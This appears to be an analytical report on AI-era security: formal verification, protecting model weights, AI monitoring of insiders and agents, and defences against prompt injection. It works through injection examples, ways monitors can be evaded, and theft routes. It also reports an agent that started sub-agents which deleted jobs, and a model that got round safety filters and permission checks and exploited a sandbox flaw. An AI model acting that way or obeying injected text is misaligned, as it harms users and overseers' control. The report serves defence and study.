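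Verified programs also usually depend on unverified ones. The Ethereum Foundation examined the proofs for SP1, a system for showing that a computer ran a program correctly. The proofs assumed, among other things, that memory behaved consistently and that certain lookup tables were correct. Developers had listed these assumptions, but a customer who sees only the word "verified" may not know about them. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes a verification company rewriting its documentation to state such limits more precisely.

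Proofs about code can't stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller, or an administrator from granting an account too much access. Some properties are also too vague to specify. To prove that "this agent behaves well", someone would first have to define good behaviour mathematically for every email, request and web page the agent might encounter, and nobody knows how. A proof can cover a narrower property, such as that the agent's software never sends email to an address outside an approved list. Some designs for restricting agents rely on such rules.

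### Proving a small core

Supporters of verification accept most of these limits, but reply that a proof is still worth having if it covers the parts on which everything else depends. The standard example is an isolating kernel such as seL4. Proofcraft argues that seL4's proofs prevent an attack on a non-critical application from spreading to a critical one. The hospital in the earlier example could in principle have kept its abandoned appointment system in a compartment isolated by such a kernel. An intruder could still have read the appointments, but could not have used the system to reach the machines that control medical equipment unless the hospital had connected the two.

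In *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, Galois argues that if proofs took little effort to produce, defenders could stop racing to repair the next vulnerability. That is plausible for a kernel or an encryption library, which is small, changes slowly and has a purpose that people can define. It is much less plausible for a browser or an office suite, where each new feature needs a new specification and often a new proof.

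*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines and making concrete plans for getting people to adopt the verified versions. Curl, at 176,000 lines, would just qualify. The essay treats verification as one measure among several, because larger programs and organisations with little money need help sooner.

For AI agents, a verified core could include the software that isolates them and the software that checks their actions. A proof of either would still hold against a much more capable model, which is the strongest argument that today's security work will last. But isolation doesn't stop an agent from misusing access it legitimately has, such as permission to send the director's email.

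### Correct code with a weak design

HAWK, a method for making digital signatures, illustrates another limit of cryptographic software. Digital signatures let a recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that an international team, including researchers at Leiden, designed the method to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate in a US government process for choosing new standards, and nobody had deployed it.

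On 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a cryptographic scheme. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but Anthropic says the model needed only 60 hours to halve its effective key strength. That reduces an attacker's work by far more than half. For example, breaking a scheme with 128 bits of strength takes about 2^128 steps, while breaking one with 64 bits takes about 2^64, which is 18 billion billion times fewer.

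A proof that a program implemented HAWK perfectly would still be valid today, because the weakness was in the mathematics the program was supposed to follow. Security proofs in cryptography generally assume that some mathematical problem is too hard for an attacker to solve, so a better method of solving it can undermine them even if the code and the proof contain no errors.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). They could have strengthened it by doubling the size of its keys, but that would have removed many of its advantages, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says*.

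This was a success for defenders because the weakness was found, and HAWK withdrawn, before anyone relied on it. Standards bodies hold public reviews to find such weaknesses. If this one had been found after adoption, every product that used HAWK would have had to replace it, and an attacker who found the weakness first could have forged signatures in the meantime.

The same skill could do harm if someone used it against cryptography that people already depend on. Anthropic's announcement also included a new attack on a deliberately weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. That attack doesn't affect AES as people use it. If a future model finds a serious weakness in a deployed cipher, defenders will have to replace the cipher on billions of devices.

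## Securing the companies that train and hold AI models

An AI company has to protect its models as well as the software they run on. Much of the case for AI-led defence depends on developers controlling who uses their strongest models and for what, and they lose that control if someone steals the weights.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, have identical weights, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of a company document. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the public with extra filters that block dangerous requests, and Mythos 5 only to invited organisations. The filters are separate from the weights, so anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5.

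Using stolen weights is also far cheaper than training a model. RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model cost less than half a cent per 750 words. A thief would also need the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, but it takes much less data to describe than the weights, more employees know it, and the thief may be able to work it out from the weights.

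### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from governments, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Many don't involve a software flaw. A thief might bribe an employee, get a spy hired, tamper with equipment before delivery or break into the building. RAND then defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop.

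| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Skilled individuals, and capable groups with more important targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Well-known hacker groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Intelligence agencies that can run more than 100 such operations a year |
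| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of targets that such a state most wants |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND wants two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND describes SL5 more cautiously than the other levels, saying that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

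The upper levels make work much less convenient. At SL5, a company would keep its model weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies used to serve customers. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. They also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. At a limit of one megabyte per second, copying out a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days, which gives defenders a long time to notice. Some experts considered such limits extremely useful and easy to work with, while others considered them ineffective and harmful to legitimate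 work.

### Where developers stand in 2026

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described a programme to protect model weights against most attackers who don't work for a state, including criminal groups and corporate spies. For example, a second employee must approve access to weights, and only company-managed devices can log in to the systems that hold them. The programme does not aim to stop "sophisticated insiders", about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, or state operations that specifically target Anthropic. Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights.

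Anthropic's stated protection excludes the employees who could copy the weights most easily. That puts it somewhat below SL3, since RAND expects SL3 to stop insiders too.

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic was saying by August that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, could reliably stop sophisticated insiders and the most capable states. Anthropic also expects this to get harder, because it keeps adding computers at suppliers whose security varies and because AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences mature. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as the company makes its models harder to misuse through ordinary accounts.

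RAND's scale assumes that an attacker's skill, money and access rise together, but AI may be changing that. CyberScoop reported in September that, according to Anthropic, AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. A criminal still can't easily place a spy or tamper with a shipment of servers. But a company that assumes criminals have only their usual skills may be underprepared.

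Much less is public about other developers. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives only a personal estimate of the levels they have reached, because the companies don't state them. Anthropic's remark about its competitors is therefore hard to check, but it is believable because the company has little to gain by admitting that a foreign intelligence agency could steal from it.

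Anthropic is experimenting with the isolation that SL5 requires. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. It was more optimistic in its roadmap for October. Its engineers had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and the company planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The prototypes did not have equally strong physical security.

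### Using AI to do the laborious work

Companies know of many policies that would make theft harder, but people find them too slow or annoying to follow. Buck Shlegeris argued in 2024, in Redwood Research's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, that AI could make these policies practical. His argument concerns what employees can do on a company's systems, rather than flaws in the software the company uses. It also applies to most outside intruders, since they usually have to impersonate an employee first.

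An engineer who maintains an AI company's servers might use their account to copy the model weights without permission, or an outsider might do so with the engineer's stolen password. Shlegeris describes four ways AI could obstruct such theft.

A monitoring model could read every command an engineer types before it runs. If a command would send a huge file to an unknown address, the model would block it and alert another employee. If a command is only unusual, the model would let it run and mark it for review. Having a colleague approve every command would leave little time for other work, because an engineer types hundreds a day.

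The company could also take away the engineer's ability to type commands. The engineer would instead ask an AI administrator in ordinary English to, for example, move last month's logs to the archive, and the AI would write and run the command. A skilled thief might be able to hide something harmful from a monitor in a complicated command, but would find that harder to do in a plain request.

AI models could help companies give programs much narrower permissions by quickly writing and testing the necessary rules. A program that tidies up logs only needs to read one folder and write to another, but companies often give such programs far more access because exact rules take a long time to write. A single script may need 100 lines of rules, and the person writing them has to run the script, see what fails and work out which permission is missing. Shlegeris says companies rarely use SELinux,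 a set of tools for writing such rules on Linux, because it is so tedious to set up.

The last proposal is to investigate every security alert thoroughly, which security teams could do with enough AI labour. Security software may report, for example, that the engineer's account moved an unusual amount of data at three in the morning. The explanation is usually harmless, but finding it can take hours of reading code and records, so teams investigate only some alerts thoroughly.

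### What the argument assumes

Shlegeris assumes the defending model is trustworthy, meaning it isn't secretly trying to defeat the security measures. The model must also be hard to trick, because an engineer who can talk the AI administrator into copying the weights still has almost as much power as before.

The monitoring model doesn't have to be impossible to trick, because a thief inside a company gets few attempts. If the model catches 90% of attempts, someone who could keep trying without consequences would succeed after ten attempts on average, but an employee who is fired after the first failure has only a 10% chance of ever succeeding. Shlegeris admits that spies could practise at home on public models. For some tasks, the company could also prevent the monitoring model from seeing any text the suspect wrote.

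This reasoning works better for employees than for outsiders. A company can fire an employee it catches, but a foreign agency whose stolen password stops working can steal another. The agency may also learn something from each failure, although a well-run company would watch more closely after the first attempt.

AI supervision of staff also doesn't stop attacks that bypass staff accounts, such as tampering with a server or breaking into a data centre. RAND warns that strong security against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weak security against another. Transferring employees' powers to an AI administrator creates a new risk, because anyone who gained control of it would have all of those powers.

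Shlegeris was "very unsure" whether these measures would radically reduce the overall risk, but was more confident that powerful AI with a good understanding of a company's network should be able to make insiders much less likely to take large amounts of data. Companies had no plans for such measures in 2024, but Shlegeris thought they might be able to introduce them quickly once powerful AI was available.

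### What companies do now

Anthropic has since built something close to the monitoring part, but mainly to watch AI agents. Shlegeris had pointed out that the same methods could restrain AI models that a company doesn't trust. In February 2026, Anthropic said that a model reviewed at least 10% of the code edits and commands that agents made for more than 90% of its employees. The first model flagged about 10,000 cases a week, a second removed common false alarms, and a third summarised the rest. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full records.

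A person therefore read only about one in 500 flagged cases in full. Without AI, nobody could have sorted through the rest. Anthropic also tested the monitor on 187 invented attack scenarios, and it caught 91% of them. It did slightly better on two smaller sets that outsiders supplied. These results are encouraging, but real thieves would study the monitor and adapt to it. The February report also doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

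Anthropic's monitoring of agent traffic was still uneven in August. According to ai.rud.is, its monitors read everything in one category but only 0.2% of another, where that summer's hacking incidents took place. If the company picks that 0.2% at random, someone could make about 350 requests before the chance that a monitor had read any of them reached 50%. An employee of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic had fixed by the time of the report.

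Monitoring also fails where nobody keeps records. In one incident, an Anthropic employee gave an agent a broad task on a sensitive computing cluster, and the company wasn't logging that employee's AI use. The agent started other agents, one of which deleted many other jobs. The company found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the deletion was a mistake but can't be sure without a record. A human thief using the same gap would have had no reason to delete anything, so the company might not have noticed the theft.

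Most of this monitoring happens after the agent has acted. That may be enough to spot recurring bad behaviour, but it is a poor defence against theft because a company can't recall stolen weights. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic built a real-time monitor for its tests. If a model tries to escape the test or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is almost the same as Shlegeris's first proposal, but applied to a model instead of an engineer.

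Anthropic plans to extend such scrutiny to people. It aims to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, and to have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. By the same date, it aims to have a system that investigates misuse of its products with little or no human help.

An intrusion in April 2026 shows why faster investigation would be valuable. According to ai.rud.is, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key to several models, including Mythos Preview. They could reach that model for about two weeks, but did not get any weights. Anthropic contained the intrusion within 90 minutes of learning about it, so nearly all of that time passed before it noticed.

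The best measured comparison between AI and human labour comes from a related task, testing the filters that block requests about biological weapons. Anthropic compared an automated attacker with human bounty hunters on the same eight questions and three generations of filters. The automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations, and took one or two days instead of weeks or months. So AI can do some laborious security work very well. This also raises a concern about Shlegeris's argument, because a thief with a similar system could look for ways past a monitoring model just as fast.

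These figures are all Anthropic's own, and some come second-hand from a blog. None measures how many human intruders an AI monitor stopped, or compares response times with and without AI. The evidence shows that a large company can have AI read far more activity than its staff could, but whether this prevents theft is still unknown.

### Anthropic's decision to delay training

AI labour has not made security easy, even for a company with some of the strongest models in the world. In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new product features, and temporarily moved some researchers off model training. It also set its computing clusters to block any outgoing traffic that had not been approved. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

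In November the company decided that this was not enough for its next model. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company mainly wanted to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from building more capable models to this work. Amodei may extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory in January, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic had separately paused the release of new models to improve its filters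 against misuse, though Johnson treats the pretraining delay as a postponed release.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Money was probably not the obstacle, since Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company had raised $81 billion on the stock market eleven days earlier. The company lacked time. Amodei had made the general point in September, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the growth of AI's abilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that society may need the option to buy time for several purposes, including developing security measures.

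The delay is fairly strong evidence that security does not keep pace on its own, even at a company that uses AI throughout its work. It doesn't refute Shlegeris, because Anthropic had not yet implemented most of the four proposals. Security was also only one reason for the delay, and Anthropic hasn't said how much of the six weeks each purpose needed. One reader of StanislavKrym's post about the announcement wondered whether the pause was real, since the company might have finished one round of pretraining and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick.

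Other dates suggest the gap will be hard to close. Anthropic's roadmap sets a target of July 2027 for completing its main programme of security improvements. In the same document, the company considers it plausible that AI could do the work of large teams of top researchers, in fields such as weapons development, as soon as early 2027. If both dates hold, the models will be worth stealing for that kind of work months before Anthropic completes the improvements.

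*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) includes an estimate of how much the delay would slow AI down, made by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small largely because Anthropic's other research continues. By comparison, the group estimates that waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, if the company kept to the rule throughout.

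Anthropic's security staff get at least six extra weeks before the next model's weights exist, which is useful if they spend the time well. The rest of the world gets only two to three more days to prepare for dangerous AI. Thieves can already target the company's current models, including one it considers too dangerous to sell without filters.

### Security as a way of buying time

An older view in debates about AI risk is that security at AI companies mainly gives developers time to work out how to make AI safe. On this view, nobody is close to making the whole internet withstand a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and individuals hunting for flaws do little to change that. The useful work is narrower, such as keeping human thieves out of AI companies. Suppose a leading developer pauses just before its model becomes dangerous, to work out how to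 make it safe. The pause achieves nothing if somebody steals the unfinished model and completes it carelessly. Good security prevents the theft, but the developer still has to make the model safe.

The record of repairs supports the pessimism about the internet. Thousands of the flaws that Anthropic found with existing models and reported to open-source projects still have no known patch. A superintelligence would presumably find others, and could also use machines like the hospital's, which nobody will ever patch.

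A company's own network is much easier to defend, because one owner can decide who uses it and record what they do. Supporters of the older view already had in mind military research sites, where guards search staff for memory sticks on the way out, and wanted the same benefits with less intrusion. Shlegeris's proposals could plausibly achieve part of this, though employees may not find it less intrusive to have an AI model read everything they type.

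Protecting a model's weights from theft delays rivals only until they train a similar model themselves. That will probably take about as long as the developer's lead, which Amodei estimates is rarely more than a few months over other leading American developers, or six to twelve months over Chinese models. Stolen ideas could shorten that time. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a new training method, unlike a file of weights, may leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

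Some security work lasts, and the older view is less convincing if it implies otherwise. A sound proof that a kernel enforces isolation can remain valid, and removing an employee's access to weights permanently prevents theft through that access. Measures like these could outlast the lead they were meant to protect, and the company could reuse them for its next model. They will not help against a rival that has trained an equally capable model without stealing anything.

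## Protecting agents from hostile instructions

Even if a company guarded its model weights perfectly and ran its agents on flawless software, a stranger might still be able to redirect one of those agents by sending it an email. Suppose a director asks an agent to summarise the morning's messages. One, from a caterer, lists next week's menu and ends by asking any AI assistant to begin its summary with the word "lunch". If the agent does so, the caterer's prompt injection has worked, because the agent has followed an instruction that the director didn't give.

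This injection is harmless, but an agent that obeys it might also obey a line asking for the director's diary. Commercial products have been vulnerable to harmful injections. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot catalogued in 2025, through which an injection could extract data without the user doing anything.

### Why no patch removes it

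Programmers have largely solved an older problem that looks much the same, called SQL injection after a language for database commands. This flaw let outsiders insert their own commands into the program that Gaynor's team repaired. The fix is to send the command and the outsider's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an essay the NCSC published in December 2025, David C argues that this cure has no equivalent for language models. A model receives the director's request and the caterer's email as a single stream of tokens (short pieces of text) and predicts the next token. Nothing in its design marks some tokens as instructions and others as data. Developers can label the email as untrusted, scan it for suspicious passages or train the model to give untrusted text less weight.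 These methods all try to add a distinction that the model itself lacks, so David C thinks developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as fully as SQL injection.

Developers also couldn't forbid agents to act on requests in emails. If the caterer writes that lunch has moved to one o'clock, the director probably wants the agent to change the calendar.

David C suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special powers that someone with fewer powers can trick into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but David C expects language models to remain confusable, so designers have to make attacks less likely to succeed and less damaging when they do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be a poor choice for it.

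Companies are now adding language models to most of their applications, and David C fears a wave of break-ins like the one from SQL injection. People described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after websites everywhere had come to depend on databases without protecting them.

### Training agents to resist

AI developers have put much of their effort into making models harder to fool. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user.

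OpenAI trained a second model to attack the agent. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and the training strengthens those that work. The attacking model drafts a hostile text and sends it to a simulator, which returns a record of how the agent would reason and act. The attacking model revises the text and tries again several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's reasoning to outsiders, so its attacker has an advantage over real ones.

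The attacking model learned to lead the agent through harmful tasks of dozens or hundreds of steps. Some of its strategies were new to OpenAI's human testers and outside researchers. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the attacks that still worked and released it to all Atlas users. It also used records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model.

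Anthropic described a similar programme in November 2025. During training it places injections in simulated web pages and rewards Claude for recognising and refusing them. Separate filters scan all untrusted material the agent reads. Anthropic tested the result with an automated attacker that combined methods known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. Anthropic's earlier safeguards lowered this only to 7.6%, and its improved ones to 1.4%.

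Those percentages are for single attacks, and an attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be much lower, but it would still be well above 1.4%. Anthropic called even a 1% rate a meaningful risk.

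Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that agents became easier to hijack after training on more injection attacks. A large collection of attacks may contain the same one thousands of times, and an agent trained on it presumably learns to recognise that attack and little else.

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks, whereas OpenAI stressed that its attacking model had found strategies people missed. Neither company expected training to eliminate prompt injection. OpenAI compared the problem to scams, said it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive.

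### Limiting what an agent can do

Designers can instead assume that hostile text will sometimes fool the model, and limit the harm it can do when that happens. David C quotes a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from somebody, its permissions should drop to that person's. The caterer can't open the director's diary, so an agent reading the caterer's email shouldn't be able to either. The rule is safe but inconvenient, because a useful reply to the caterer may depend on what is in the diary.

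CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is meant to keep more of the agent's usefulness. It builds on Simon Willison's idea of dividing the work between a model that can take actions and another that reads untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose the director tells the agent to summarise this week's invitations and email the summary to the deputy director.

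1. A planning model receives the director's request and a description of the available tools. It sees none of the invitations. It writes a short program, which in simplified form might be:

```
invitations = read_invitations("this week")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these", invitations)
send_email(to="deputy", body=summary)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not an AI model, runs the program. It fetches the invitations and stores them without showing them to the planning model.

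3. A quarantined model reads the invitations and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it can't send email or open files.

4. The interpreter records where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before using any tool, it checks this record against the security policy. Here it might confirm that the deputy may see the director's invitations.

5. If the check succeeds, the interpreter sends the email.

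Suppose one invitation contains an instruction to send the director's appointments to an outside address. The quarantined model may be fooled and write something odd in the summary. But nothing goes to the outside address, because the program has only one step that sends email, and the planning model set the recipient before anyone opened the invitation.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can use its tools only as set out in a plan based on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted text can't add a step to the plan, even if the quarantined model follows instructions in that text.

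Untrusted text can still influence the steps already in the plan. It may make the summary false. If the plan tells the agent to phone the director about anything urgent, a stranger can trigger the call by claiming urgency. And if the director says "send the contract to the address in the lawyer's last email", the address comes from untrusted text. Only the policy check in step 4 can then keep the contract from going to the wrong person, and only if someone has written a policy that covers this case.

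*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox. A sandbox that lets an agent send email lets it send any email, including one containing private data, while CaMeL can block a particular email because of where its contents came from. The paper also recommends replacing the restricted form of Python that CaMeL uses for its plans with a simpler language designed for security, because some features of Python make a plan hard to analyse in advance.

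### What the limits cost

An agent that must plan before it sees the data will fail at some tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this with five models on 112 tasks in managing industrial equipment, in which a coordinating agent gives work to four specialised ones. Running every agent under CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

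Most failures occurred because the result of one step showed that the task needed another step, which the plan didn't include. In several other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the machine or dates requested and returned data for something similar. The coordinating agent's program, written beforehand, didn't detect the substitution and continued.

To measure security, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 tests per model on a different set of tasks with injections planted in them. On average, 12.9% of the injections succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Nearly all of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, injections worked on Fable 5 in only 1.5% of tests and on GPT-5.5 in none. For the strongest models, these experiments show a clear drawback and hardly any measured benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's perfect score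 may mean only that the benchmark's attacks were too weak. The reason to use CaMeL with a strong model is its guarantee, which also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet.

The 0.2% amounts to about nine successful attacks, which exposed a weakness in how the agents passed requests to each other. Each specialised agent trusted the coordinating agent as its user, so when the coordinating agent put text from a website into a request, the next agent's planning model received that text as a trusted instruction. This made the group vulnerable even though each agent was secure on its own. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, some request can cause this failure in any hierarchy of two or more such agents if at least one tool returns untrusted data.

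The proposed defense gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and an interpreter that rejects any instruction derived from a tool's output. No attack in the tests got past it. It reduced the share of tasks completed by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

The interpreter can miss some indirect ways in which one value depends on another. This is an ordinary software flaw, so programmers can patch it or try to rule it out with a proof. In this case, hardening conventional software does help protect an agent's behaviour.

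CaMeL suits agents that use tools with clear meanings, such as one for sending email. Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, since a click may open a menu or delete a file depending on where it lands. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a planning model wrote a complete plan without seeing the screen, including what to do if a cookie notice appeared or a click failed. The plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for CaMeL agents using ordinary tools. Roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that never ran.

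With this approach, leading models kept up to 57% of their performance. Some small open models improved by up to 19%, perhaps because the detailed planning helped them. Attackers still couldn't add steps to the plan, but Foerster and colleagues showed that a deceptive page could make the agent take the wrong branch of it. They tested extra checks against this and concluded that any such defence will work only some of the time.

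### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a three-week public contest. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran the contest with support from several AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. In total, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply concealed this.

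Contestants successfully attacked every model. They succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2% of the total. Success rates by model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to make it take, so real attackers would usually do worse with a single message.

However, low success rates gave little protection against persistent attackers. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, with no sign that people were running out of attacks that worked. Even Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. One contestant submitted 63 nearly identical successful attacks, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also tended to work on the other models. When Dziemian and colleagues tried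 44 of them on those models, between 44% and 81% succeeded.

Developers have since replaced most of those models. Many of the newer figures come from Anthropic through news reports. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives earlier results for comparison. VentureBeat covers Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and The Decoder covers the later Opus 5.

| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Attacker succeeded |
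|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 1 | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 using a screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 using a screen, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 using a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan injection test | 15 | 5.5% |
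| Opus 5, Gray Swan injection test | 15 | 2.0% |

The rows for Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 can't be compared directly because the tests differ. Results also depend heavily on the setting, since Opus 4.6 resisted every hostile instruction in a restricted coding task but followed them most of the time when it worked through a screen.

More attempts also help an attacker, but less than the success rate for a single attempt implies. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would almost always succeed. The measured figure was 63%, which suggests that the model resists nearly every attack in some scenarios and fails quickly in others.

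Attacks on Opus 5 also failed in all 129 scenarios with browser agents. That is remarkable only a few months after Opus 4.6, but the result is statistically consistent with failure in as many as 2.3% of similar scenarios, so it doesn't establish that the model has solved the problem for browsers, as The Decoder's headline suggested it might have. Defences that did well against a fixed set of attacks have often failed against attackers who adapted to them. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. As a security vendor, PromptArmor has an obvious commercial interest in that finding. Anthropic has no such interest, yet it still calls prompt injection the biggest risk facing AI tools that use a browser in its safety advice for users of its Chrome extension.

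OpenAI's figures from October 2026 fit the same pattern. Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injections but 97.13% against indirect ones, which arrive in material an agent reads. The 2.87% shortfall on indirect injections is about one case in 35.

### What a more capable agent inherits

Limits on access, isolation from other systems and logging don't depend on which model an agent uses. If the director's agent can't pay invoices, replacing its model with a much cleverer one won't change that. David C recommends logging a model's inputs, outputs and use of tools, because attackers usually need several tries to perfect an attack and their failed attempts may expose them.

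CaMeL's guarantee should also hold if the model changes, and better models seem to lose less performance under it. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, task completion fell by 13.4 points for the strongest models and 21.6 for the average model, presumably because the strongest were better at predicting what a plan would need. The trend was not perfectly regular, and the tests covered only five models. If it continues, this kind of protection will prevent fewer tasks from being completed as agents become more capable.

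These limits work only if the agent can't get around them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very rare ones in which it started other agents with the checks switched off. These cases occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and the company concluded that the model was trying to finish its user's task. An outside tester also saw the model use a flaw in a sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. An attacker who fooled a model like this could exploit its ability to get around restrictions. Permission checks therefore need to run in software the agent can't change, and flaws in that software become more dangerous as agents get better at finding them.

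Trained resistance is less durable because it is part of one model's weights. OpenAI describes its training as burning robustness into one version of the model. The company can reuse its methods and its collection of attacks on the next version, and it expects its attacking model to improve as the underlying models do. Filters can also carry over between models. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of four Claude models, attacks succeeded 8.0% to 13.8% of the time without safeguards and 1.4% to 2.4% of the time with its improved safeguards.

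Each new model still needs its own tests, because resistance to hostile instructions doesn't always improve. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several kinds of agent work. On one benchmark, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 9.6% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 6.0% against Opus 4.7. A single model's results can also vary between tests. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 had the best score yet on Gray Swan's injection test in June 2026, but it scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on safety tests for coding and computer use.

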